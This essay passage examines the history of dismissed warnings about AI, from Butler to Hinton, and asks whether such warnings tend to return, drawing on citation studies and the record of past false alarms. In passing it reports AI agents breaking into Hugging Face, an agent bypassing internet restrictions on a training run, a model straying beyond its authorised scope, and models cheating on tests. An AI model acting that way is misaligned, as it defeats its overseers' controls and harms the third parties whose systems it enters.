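Decisions by companies are harder to interpret. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent bypassed the internet restrictions on a training run. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use with tools for its most capable models, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of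 GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

These decisions cost money, and nobody forced OpenAI to make them. But OpenAI was responding to its own incidents and test results, not only to the warnings. The warnings probably helped it prepare to respond. Because some people in the industry had taken loss of control seriously for years, OpenAI had tests for it and staff who knew what a failure meant.

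Anthropic moved the other way in February 2026, dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, February 2026). The reasoning resembles Butler's argument from competition. Anthropic still suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer, but outsiders could no longer hold it to a promise to pause.

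The American government has declined to supply what the companies gave up. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI, and a few days earlier he had said that the country was not going to put on the brakes. He had also agreed with China to hold regular talks on superintelligence and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, so his government evidently considered the danger real enough to discuss with a rival even though it refused to slow down.

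By early October, the concern had changed what companies must publish and what they test for, and had delayed some models by weeks or months. No large state had adopted a policy of slowing development.

### Those who still disagree

LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 award, has not joined the other two in their warnings. He ran AI research at Meta until 2025, then started a company to build a different kind of system. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. They said evolution gave that drive to social animals such as apes, and there is no reason to expect it in a machine that did not evolve. Hinton accepts part of this, and wrote in his 2023 abstract that digital minds should be less prone to war because they did not evolve. But Hinton's argument from subgoals does not depend on an inherited drive, so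 LeCun's point about apes does not refute it. LeCun's better reply is that engineers will design the objectives and can build limits into them. That may work, but it assumes a solution to the problem that Russell and Hinton say nobody has solved.

LeCun also thinks that language models are the wrong machines to worry about. In September 2026 he was still calling them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. In 2024 he had compared what they learn from with what a child sees:

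- A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. At 20 million bytes a second through the optic nerves, that comes to roughly 10¹⁵ bytes.
- A large language model of the time had trained on about 10¹³ word fragments of two bytes each, or 2 × 10¹³ bytes.

On these figures, the child has received about 50 times as much data. However, most of what an eye sends barely changes from one moment to the next, and children born blind grow up intelligent. Still, the calculation shows how little of the world reaches a machine through text. It is unclear whether text is enough for human-level intelligence, but a system does not need that level of intelligence to break into another company's computers.

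The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes nearly that argument. In September 2026 he disputed claims that GPT-6 Astra amounted to general intelligence, as Expansión's *AGI has arrived* reported. But he had signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, and that spring he wrote that the risk from AI is not the same as the risk from superhuman AI. Unreliable systems can do great damage if enough people connect them to things that matter. Marcus doubts the machines' abilities but not the danger, a position close to Wiener's, so he is easy to misclassify when people divide the field into believers and doubters.

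Others object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as discriminatory policing and the concentration of power in a few companies. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk, drawn from a September 2024 search of two large academic databases. They found bold claims with little support, vague ideas about machine consciousness, and few discussions of who owns the infrastructure. They borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with present suffering.

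This criticism of those papers is largely convincing. Several of them treat machine awareness as the point at which danger begins, though none of the arguments from Wiener to Hinton depends on awareness. But much technical work on AI safety appears at conferences or online rather than in journals, so the sample may miss the best of the field. The review's claim that Trump's allies have made the existential-risk agenda central to American policymaking is also hard to reconcile with his refusal to slow AI.

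In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) objects that there is no reason to believe a program built for a fixed goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose. That is probably right, but Bostrom and Hinton describe control as a means to other goals. Grba makes a stronger objection when he asks whose values a machine should be aligned with. Russell's work mostly assumes that human interests can be reconciled, and people already harmed by badly designed systems have reason to doubt that.

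In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments that tested the claim about displaced attention with about 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Participants who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about those risks but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more. This is evidence against displacement among the public, but legislators and funders, who are the critics' main concern, have limited time and money and may behave differently.

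### What the old authors contributed

Wiener, Turing and Good are largely missing from the most important statements. The extinction statement names nobody. The Bletchley declaration doesn't mention Turing or Good, although both had worked in the grounds where the delegates met, and British officials had chosen the house for its place in the history of computing. Hinton mentions none of the three in his 2023 abstracts or in his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, where he warned that "we have no idea whether we can stay in control". The international report bases its assessment of loss of control on tests of current models, so its conclusions don't depend on citing Turing or Wiener.

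Wiener's warning had one clear route to the people who changed their minds: Russell's *Human Compatible*, which discusses it. The book did not persuade Bengio at the time, but Wiener's argument may have influenced him through it, since he already understood the problem when ChatGPT alarmed him more than three years later. He acted on the argument only after seeing that evidence.

Turing influenced how Bengio and Hinton judged the evidence, through the test he proposed in a 1950 paper. Bengio wrote that the best systems were "essentially passing the Turing test", and Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* reports that Hinton thought so too. The test gave them a familiar standard for judging ChatGPT, which had met it decades early. Turing's 1951 prediction that machines would take control seems to have played no part. The test is also a popular point of reference in the 81 papers that Bareis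 and colleagues reviewed.

Good's case differs again because people repeat his idea without naming him. Obsolete describes Bengio's fear that human-level systems could improve their own capabilities and become, in effect, a more intelligent species. This is Good's argument, passed on by Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom, so counting citations would understate his contribution.

Critics of the warnings cite Good too. Grba traces the idea of a runaway machine to Good, and before him to the mathematician John von Neumann, in an account of AI speculation that also covers science fiction and religious longing. Supporters cite the same two men to show that serious people have worried about this for a long time. The idea's age is compatible with both accounts, and neither side's argument would be weaker without Good.

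## What the cases share, and whether dismissed warnings tend to return

The eight warnings below range from Butler's letter of 1863 to Weld and Etzioni's paper of 1994. Vinge and Joy are omitted because they mainly continued older arguments. "Years of neglect" means the time between a warning and the first substantial use of its argument. These figures are approximate because a text can stay in print for decades while nobody uses its argument.

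| Warning | Claim | Main ground of dismissal | Years of neglect | Who brought it back | What had changed | Type of return | Level of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butler, 1863 | Competition will put people under their machines | It read as satire | about 160 | Hendrycks; Kulveit and colleagues | AI was taking over more human work | Rediscovery | Research |
| Turing, 1951 | Cleverer machines will take control | It sounded like a joke, and few people read it | 53 | Editors of his papers | A widely read edition appeared | Retrospective adoption | Public attention |
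| Wiener, 1960 | A fast machine with the wrong purpose does harm before anyone can stop it | Machines have no will, and were weak | 56 | Russell and colleagues | Learning machines worked | Mostly retrospective adoption | Research and institutions |
| Good, 1965 | Machines that design better machines will leave people behind | Nobody could do much with it | 28 | Vinge, Yudkowsky, Bostrom | Computers were much faster | Revival | Research and institutions, then company policy |
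| Weizenbaum, 1976 | People should keep some judgements for themselves | Critics called it moralistic and vague | 49 | Bereaved parents and legislators | Millions of people used chatbots | Rediscovery in law, revival in research | Laws, but only on attachment and deception |
| Job loss, 1949 and 1964 | Machines will cause mass unemployment | Growing demand created new jobs | never long | Economists and journalists | A slump or a new machine | Continuous | A national commission |
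| Michie and Kopec, 1983 | People will rely on machines they cannot follow | Few people outside the field noticed it | about 30 | Michie's students; interpretability researchers | Neural networks gave useful answers | Revival and rediscovery | Research |
| Weld and Etzioni, 1994 | A machine with the right purpose can still do damage | It applied to a narrow kind of program | 18 | Armstrong; Amodei and colleagues | Researchers expected more capable agents | Rediscovery, then retrospective adoption | Research |

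The periods of neglect in the table get shorter over time, from 160 years for Butler to 18 for Weld and Etzioni, but probably only because the table can't yet include recent warnings that will go unused for longer. A warning from 1994 that goes unused for a century couldn't be added until 2094.

Critics answered only three of the eight warnings at any length: Wiener's, Weizenbaum's and the one about jobs. The other five were laughed at, ignored or read by few people. Nobody had offered a refutation of these five, so when one comes back, its return does not show that it overcame one.

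### Four explanations of return

Improvements in machines explain more of the cases in the table than anything else does. Researchers had nothing to work on in Wiener's article until learning machines could pursue a goal with some success, and Michie's worry became pressing once neural networks gave good answers that nobody could explain. Good's case fits worst, because Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom built on his argument between 1993 and 2014, a decade or more before machines could do AI research. They were reacting to faster computers and to what they expected those computers to do. The explanation would cover Good's case if it counted expected machines as well as real ones, but this would also weaken it, since researchers had been expecting thinking machines within a few decades ever since the 1950s.

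A committed group explains Good's case much better. The Extropians and the Singularity Institute kept discussing his idea for years when few AI researchers wanted it. This explanation fits Weizenbaum's case worst, because he left admirers but no organised following, and the California law owes more to a grieving mother's campaign than to anyone who had read him. Butler's case is harder to classify. Nobody preserved his argument, but Hendrycks, who reached a similar one, worked in a field that Good's followers had helped to create, so a group can apparently build an audience for arguments it never preserved.

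Respected insiders got people to listen to several of the warnings. Russell did this for Wiener's warning, and Hinton and Bengio did it for the warning about loss of control in general. The fear of lost jobs fits this explanation worst. A national commission that included a leading economist rejected the diagnosis in 1966, and many economists have doubted it since, yet it comes back when the economy slumps. Wiener and Weizenbaum were both professors at MIT, but being insiders did not help them much either. This explanation also overlaps with the one about stronger machines, because Selman, Hinton and Bengio all said they changed their minds when they saw what the machines could do.

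A visible event mattered most for Weizenbaum's warning, which lawmakers acted on after the deaths of teenagers who had been talking to chatbots. It mattered least for Weld and Etzioni's warning about side effects, because Armstrong took up the problem in 2012 and Amodei and colleagues did in 2016, years before the best-known accident of this kind, the deletion of the customer database in 2025. A visible event is also not enough by itself. Michie and Kopec could point to Three Mile Island, which happened four years before their report, but it did not make them famous.

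Eight cases are too few to settle the matter. Each of the four explanations either applies to a case or doesn't, which allows 16 combinations, twice as many as there are cases. A historian who wants to credit one cause can nearly always find a reading that supports it. The cases suggest only that people use a warning about machines when they have such machines or believe they soon will, and that someone still has to be in a position to raise it.

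### Resisted and premature discoveries

Sociologists of science studied neglected ideas long before anyone studied neglected warnings about AI. In 1961 Bernard Barber of Columbia University published an article in *Science* on scientists' own resistance to discovery. He thought this resistance had not received the scrutiny given to religion and ideology. In *resistance to scientific discovery*, an email to a researcher on the subject, the geneticist Lederberg (2004) said the article had 173 citations.

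Barber blamed scientists' attachment to existing theories, the boundaries between specialities, and the standing of the person who reports a finding. In one of his examples, a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh that was missing his name, taking it for the work of a crank, then found merit in it after learning who wrote it. Standing explains little about how the AI warnings were received, since Wiener was more famous than anyone who answered him. Boundaries between specialities explain more, because McCarthy had kept his new field away from cybernetics before Wiener wrote the 1960 article.

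*obstructions to new ideas*, a set of slides that cites Barber, hypothesizes that a scientist's picture of his field is fixed by about age 30, much as a first language is, and that ideas outside it feel wrong to him. This may hold on average, but Hinton was 75 when he announced his change of mind, and Wiener was 65 when he published a warning that younger men dismissed.

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent proposed a sharper test in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery* (1972). He called a discovery premature if nobody can connect its implications to accepted knowledge by a series of simple logical steps. His main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 discovery that DNA is the hereditary material. Geneticists knew of the result, but most of them pictured DNA as a chain in which the same four units repeat in the same order, and such a chain can't carry a message. At a 1950 symposium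 for the fiftieth anniversary of genetics, only one of the 20 essayists gave Avery more than a passing mention, and that essayist had doubts about his result. Opinion changed in 1952, after chemists had found that the proportions of the four units differ between species and an experiment with viruses had again pointed to DNA.

The title of Lederberg's *Reply to Gunther Stent on Alleged 'Prematurity' of the Work of Avery* shows that he did not accept the label. Scientific American, which had printed Stent's article, did not publish the reply.

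Most of the AI warnings were not premature by Stent's test. Anyone who knew Darwin's theory could follow Butler's argument, and Wiener's required only a working checkers program and a few steps of reasoning. But the warnings were neglected in the way Stent described. He wrote that Avery's colleagues had noticed his discovery and thought it important, yet did not seem able to do much with it. Researchers in 1965 were in much the same position with Wiener's and Good's warnings, except that the geneticists had lacked a theory and the AI researchers lacked machines.

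Stent also rejected the popular explanation that Avery was overlooked because of his personality. A correspondent had described Avery as quiet and self-effacing, implying that a more outspoken man would have won the argument. Wiener was more outspoken, and Samuel held Wiener's "obsession" against him. If both quiet and outspoken scientists go unheard, temperament probably isn't the main reason.

An idea can be premature in Stent's sense and still be false. One of his examples is a claim from the 1960s that an animal can acquire another's training by being injected with extract from the trained animal's tissues. Other laboratories had trouble repeating the experiments, and Stent thought the results might well be false. He called the claim premature because nobody could fit it to what was known about the brain, and he thought brain researchers were right not to work on it. He took the same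 view of telepathy.

The chemist Michael Polanyi defended this kind of judgement, although he had suffered from it himself. Around the time of the First World War, he published a theory about how gases stick to solid surfaces. Leading authorities found it ridiculous, and it took decades to come back. Half a century later, Polanyi said that the mistake could not have been avoided. He argued that scientists have to presume that evidence against the accepted view is wrong, or they would spend their lives chasing errors. According to the publisher's description of *Prematurity in Scientific Discovery*, a later UC Press book on the subject, Stent's criterion likewise makes it appropriate for scientists to ignore some hypotheses. The AI researchers who ignored Good may therefore have acted sensibly, given what they could check at the time, even if he was right.

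Some historians now doubt the familiar story of Mendel's work on heredity, the usual example of a neglected discovery. In that story, nobody noticed the work when he published it in 1866, and three botanists rediscovered his laws in 1900. These historians argue that his contemporaries did not ignore him, and that the three botanists, who were competing for priority, read a modern meaning into experiments he had done for another purpose. If the historians are right, the rediscovery was partly a case of later scientists adopting Mendel as a predecessor.

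### Measuring a paper's sleep

Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, measured delayed recognition across 22 million papers. A "sleeping beauty" is a paper that hardly anyone cites for years and that many people then cite at once. Earlier researchers had picked such papers by setting a minimum length of sleep and a minimum number of citations afterwards. Ke and colleagues wanted a score that needs no such limits:

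B = Σ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ), added up from t = 0 to t = tₘ

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year t after publication, and tₘ is the year with the most citations. ℓₜ is the height in year t of a straight line from the citations in year 0 to the citations in the peak year. The score *B*, called the beauty coefficient, adds up how far the paper's citations fall below that line each year. Dividing by cₜ makes a year count for less if people were already citing the paper, and the "max" prevents division by zero.

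Take an invented paper that reaches its peak of 10 citations in its fifth year. The line then rises by two a year.

| Year | Citations | Height of line | Shortfall | Contribution to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 12. The paper's awakening comes in year 3, when its citations are furthest below the line. A paper that gained two citations every year would score 0. Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper attacking quantum mechanics scores 2,258, with an awakening in 1994. The record score is 11,600, for a 1906 paper on adsorption in solutions with an awakening in 2002.

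Ke and colleagues suggest, as a partial explanation, that papers with very high scores are rediscovered when another discipline finds a use for them. About 80 per cent of the top 1,000 got at least three quarters of their citations from outside their own field, which fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Some of the AI warnings spread in a similar way. A novelist and a philosopher did more to spread Good's idea than other statisticians, and the field that adopted Wiener's sentence had once kept its distance from him.

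The score is a limited measure of how ideas return because it counts only citations. It can't detect a rediscovery, so if Kulveit and colleagues repeated Butler's whole argument without citing him, his score would not rise. It also can't distinguish a retrospective adoption from a revival. And because it measures attention rather than truth, a paper that scientists suddenly started citing as a famous mistake would score as high as one they suddenly found useful.

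Researchers disagree about how rare such papers are. Glänzel, in *The Myth of Delayed Recognition*, searched the citation histories of 450,000 articles indexed in 1980 and concluded that real examples are rare. Ke and colleagues answered that they are not exceptional, because scores run from low to very high with no gap between ordinary papers and sleeping beauties. Both can be right, since very high scores are uncommon but the data contain no natural threshold for "very high". *Delayed Recognition; the Co-citation Perspective* (2020) points out that although the formula has no adjustable settings, its users still have to choose a cut-off.

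Two other counts give a rate. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that a medical paper with few or no citations in its first five years has about one chance in a thousand of becoming a sleeping beauty. In physics, *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) started with 989,205 papers that nobody had cited for five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. The two rates differ mostly because the definitions do, and neither applies to warnings, which are usually bolder than the average physics paper and reach more people. But both counts start with all the neglected papers, including those that stayed neglected, whereas no history of AI warnings starts with all the dismissed warnings.

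### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two collections on hazards to health and the environment. The first, published in 2001, examined whether people could have acted soon enough to prevent harm from a selection of known hazards. In every case, people had been warned of the danger but did not act in time. The editors knew this selection was one-sided and invited industry representatives to submit examples of precautions against dangers that turned out not to exist, but received none they considered suitable.

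For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 collection, Hansen and Tickner looked for such examples. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation" and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. Most came from a handful of works, several of them by critics of regulation. They then checked each case against later scientific reviews.

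Four cases met both criteria for a false positive: a government had acted against the supposed danger, and scientists had at least "high confidence" (67 to 95 per cent) that the danger did not exist.

| Verdict on the alleged false alarm | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | acid rain |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | mobile phones |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | the MMR vaccine and autism |
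| The critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | nuclear power |
| Removing the risk would create another | 6 | nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | swine flu in 1976 |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is "misplaced" and that such mistakes are few compared with warnings wrongly ignored. The review is good evidence for the narrower claim that people who complain about false alarms are often wrong about their own examples. More than a quarter of the 88 alleged false alarms turned out to be real dangers, including the hole in the ozone layer and global warming.

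Hansen and Tickner's study is much weaker evidence that warnings are usually right, because its 4 false positives out of 88 cases don't measure how often warnings fail. The supposed link between the MMR vaccine and autism was a false alarm by any ordinary standard, and it frightened many parents, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. If the 32 unsettled cases all proved harmless, the number of false positives could rise from 4 to as many as 36. Proving that something is harmless is very hard, so a rule that demands high confidence of no harm will leave many cases unsettled for a long time. Hansen and Tickner admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they describe their choices openly enough for others to try.

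The biggest difficulty is that the 88 alarms were all prominent enough for someone to complain about decades later. An alarm that regulators looked into for a month and dropped would hardly ever enter the literature, so nobody can tell from this list how common such alarms are.

### Why histories can't give a rate of return

Histories of warnings about AI have the same difficulty, and it is worse for them. Muehlhauser compiled his timeline in 2012 by looking for early statements of ideas that his institute already cared about. He found Butler's 1863 letter because it resembles a modern worry. No historian of AI would have looked for a letter from the same year that warned of a danger from machines nobody worries about now.

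Suppose critics have dismissed 1,000 warnings about new technology. The danger is real in 100 of them and imaginary in the other 900. Over the following decades, 40 per cent of the real ones and 20 per cent of the imaginary ones come back into discussion.

| | Real danger | Imaginary danger | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Came back | 40 | 180 | 220 |
| Stayed forgotten | 60 | 720 | 780 |

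The true rate of return is 22 per cent. But a historian who works backwards from today's debates will find only the 220 warnings that came back, and will conclude that every dismissed warning returns. If he then keeps only the 40 that proved correct, he will also conclude that dismissed warnings are right. Both conclusions result from how he chose his examples.

The same figures show that a warning's return is only weak evidence that it is true. A warning picked at random has a 10 per cent chance of being right, and one that has come back has an 18 per cent chance (40 out of 220), so it is still far more likely to be wrong. How much a return should count depends on how often false alarms return too.

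| Real dangers that return | Imaginary dangers that return | Number returning | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2% | 58 | 69% |
| 40% | 20% | 220 | 18% |
| 40% | 40% | 400 | 10% |
| 40% | 60% | 580 | 7% |

In the third row, a warning's return is no evidence either way, and in the last it is slight evidence against the warning. The last row is more plausible than it looks, because people like retelling a good disaster story, and no event ever shows that a false alarm is over. A real danger tends to arrive, and then people either fix the problem or stop calling it a warning.

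A committed group can keep a false idea in circulation as easily as a true one, so a revival is better evidence of the group's commitment than of the danger. Even independent rediscovery calls for care. Stent notes that supposedly simultaneous discoveries are rarely identical on close inspection, and that people call them the same because they see an overlap. Butler's warning overlaps with that of Kulveit and colleagues on competition, but Butler's machines need people to look after them and the machines in the later paper may not. Counting the two as one warning requires a judgement about which part matters.

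Whatever brought the warning back can count for much more than the warning's history. METR's records of models cheating on their tests would support Wiener's argument just as well if he had never made it, and they would still be worth reading if everybody had agreed with him in 1960.

Two checks could reduce the problem. One is to look at the other predictions the author of a famous warning made in the same article or the same years, which nobody selected for their success. Joy warned about self-copying nanomachines alongside intelligent robots, and the nanomachines have largely dropped out of public discussion. Wiener told a union leader in 1949 to expect an unemployment crisis within twenty years, and it didn't come. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in 1978. These predictions did noticeably worse than the warnings people now quote, though three examples are not a representative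 sample either.

The other check would take more work. Someone could collect every warning about computers from one year of a newspaper or scientific journal, say 1964, without looking at what became of them, and then trace each one forward. That would give an actual rate, as the physics count does for papers. Some dismissed warnings do return, but those that never did are inherently hard to find. No such count of warnings about machines seems to exist, so how often dismissed warnings return is unknown.

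### The argument from past false alarms

People who doubt the present warnings often use this history as evidence against them. They argue that writers have predicted trouble from machines since the Luddites, that the trouble has not arrived on the scale predicted, and that the latest prediction will therefore probably fail too. James Lewis of CSIS makes this argument about jobs.

The argument deserves more respect than people worried about AI usually give it. Failed forecasts are a reason to trust the next one less, especially when it comes from similar people using similar reasoning. Anyone who names a year today should remember how wrong Good's dates were.

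The usual reply is that most of the old warnings were conditional, so years in which their conditions weren't met can't prove them wrong. Wiener's warning was about fast learning machines, and the quiet years that reassured Samuel in 1981 had hardly tested it.

The reply that machines are not yet powerful enough to test a warning is a good one, but it can be abused. If people can always give that reply, no number of years without trouble would count against the warning. People who rely on it ought to say beforehand what kind of machine would count as a test and what they expect to see. Wiener's warning holds up fairly well by this standard. He described machines that would win on points while defeating their owners' purposes, and researchers observed this once learning systems worked well enough. The warning that such systems will escape control for good, or destroy humanity, has had no comparable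 test.

Anyone alive to review past warnings of human extinction will find that none came true, however dangerous the past was, so this perfect record proves less than it appears to. It still proves something, because a world full of deadly risks should also produce many smaller disasters that leave survivors to count them, and people can look for those.

Even at face value, the argument leaves more risk than it seems to. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, Laplace's rule estimates the chance that it will happen in the next trial as (s + 1) / (n + 2). If all 20 earlier alarms were false, the chance that the next is real is 1/22, or about 4.5 per cent, a risk few people would accept when boarding an aeroplane. The rule assumes that the alarms are all alike and that nothing else is known about any of them. Neither is true here, and a sceptic could fairly object that the rule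 would also give 4.5 per cent to a prediction of an alien invasion that followed 20 false ones. But even if the comparison with earlier false alarms is accepted, it does not reduce the chance to zero.

An equally bad argument on the other side is that experts once laughed at Mendel or Wiener, so the people they laugh at now are probably right. It has the same fault, because it picks the neglected ideas that succeeded and leaves out those that failed, such as the idea that injections could transfer memories.

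How people should respond to an alarm that may be false depends on how much harm the precaution would do if it is. In 1976, for example, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill and one died, from a swine flu virus that looked like a relative of the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918–19. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans were vaccinated before officials stopped the programme because some of those vaccinated had developed a rare paralysing illness. By mid-December officials had reports of 107 cases, six of them fatal.

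Hansen and Tickner think the decision was not obviously wrong, even with hindsight, given what scientists then believed about influenza. But at a meeting that March, one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until signs of an epidemic were clearer. The minutes record no real discussion of this, though some officials reportedly considered it during a break and thought distribution would take too long. If the virus had returned, many more people might have died because of the delay. Since it did not return, storing the vaccine would have wasted some money but injured nobody.

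Precautions against AI vary in the same way. If the warnings are false, letting outside evaluators test models before release wastes some time and money, while a long halt to development would also forgo whatever good those models might have done. A government can therefore have enough reason for outside testing at a level of risk that would not justify a halt, and the failure of past alarms is a stronger argument against a halt than against testing.
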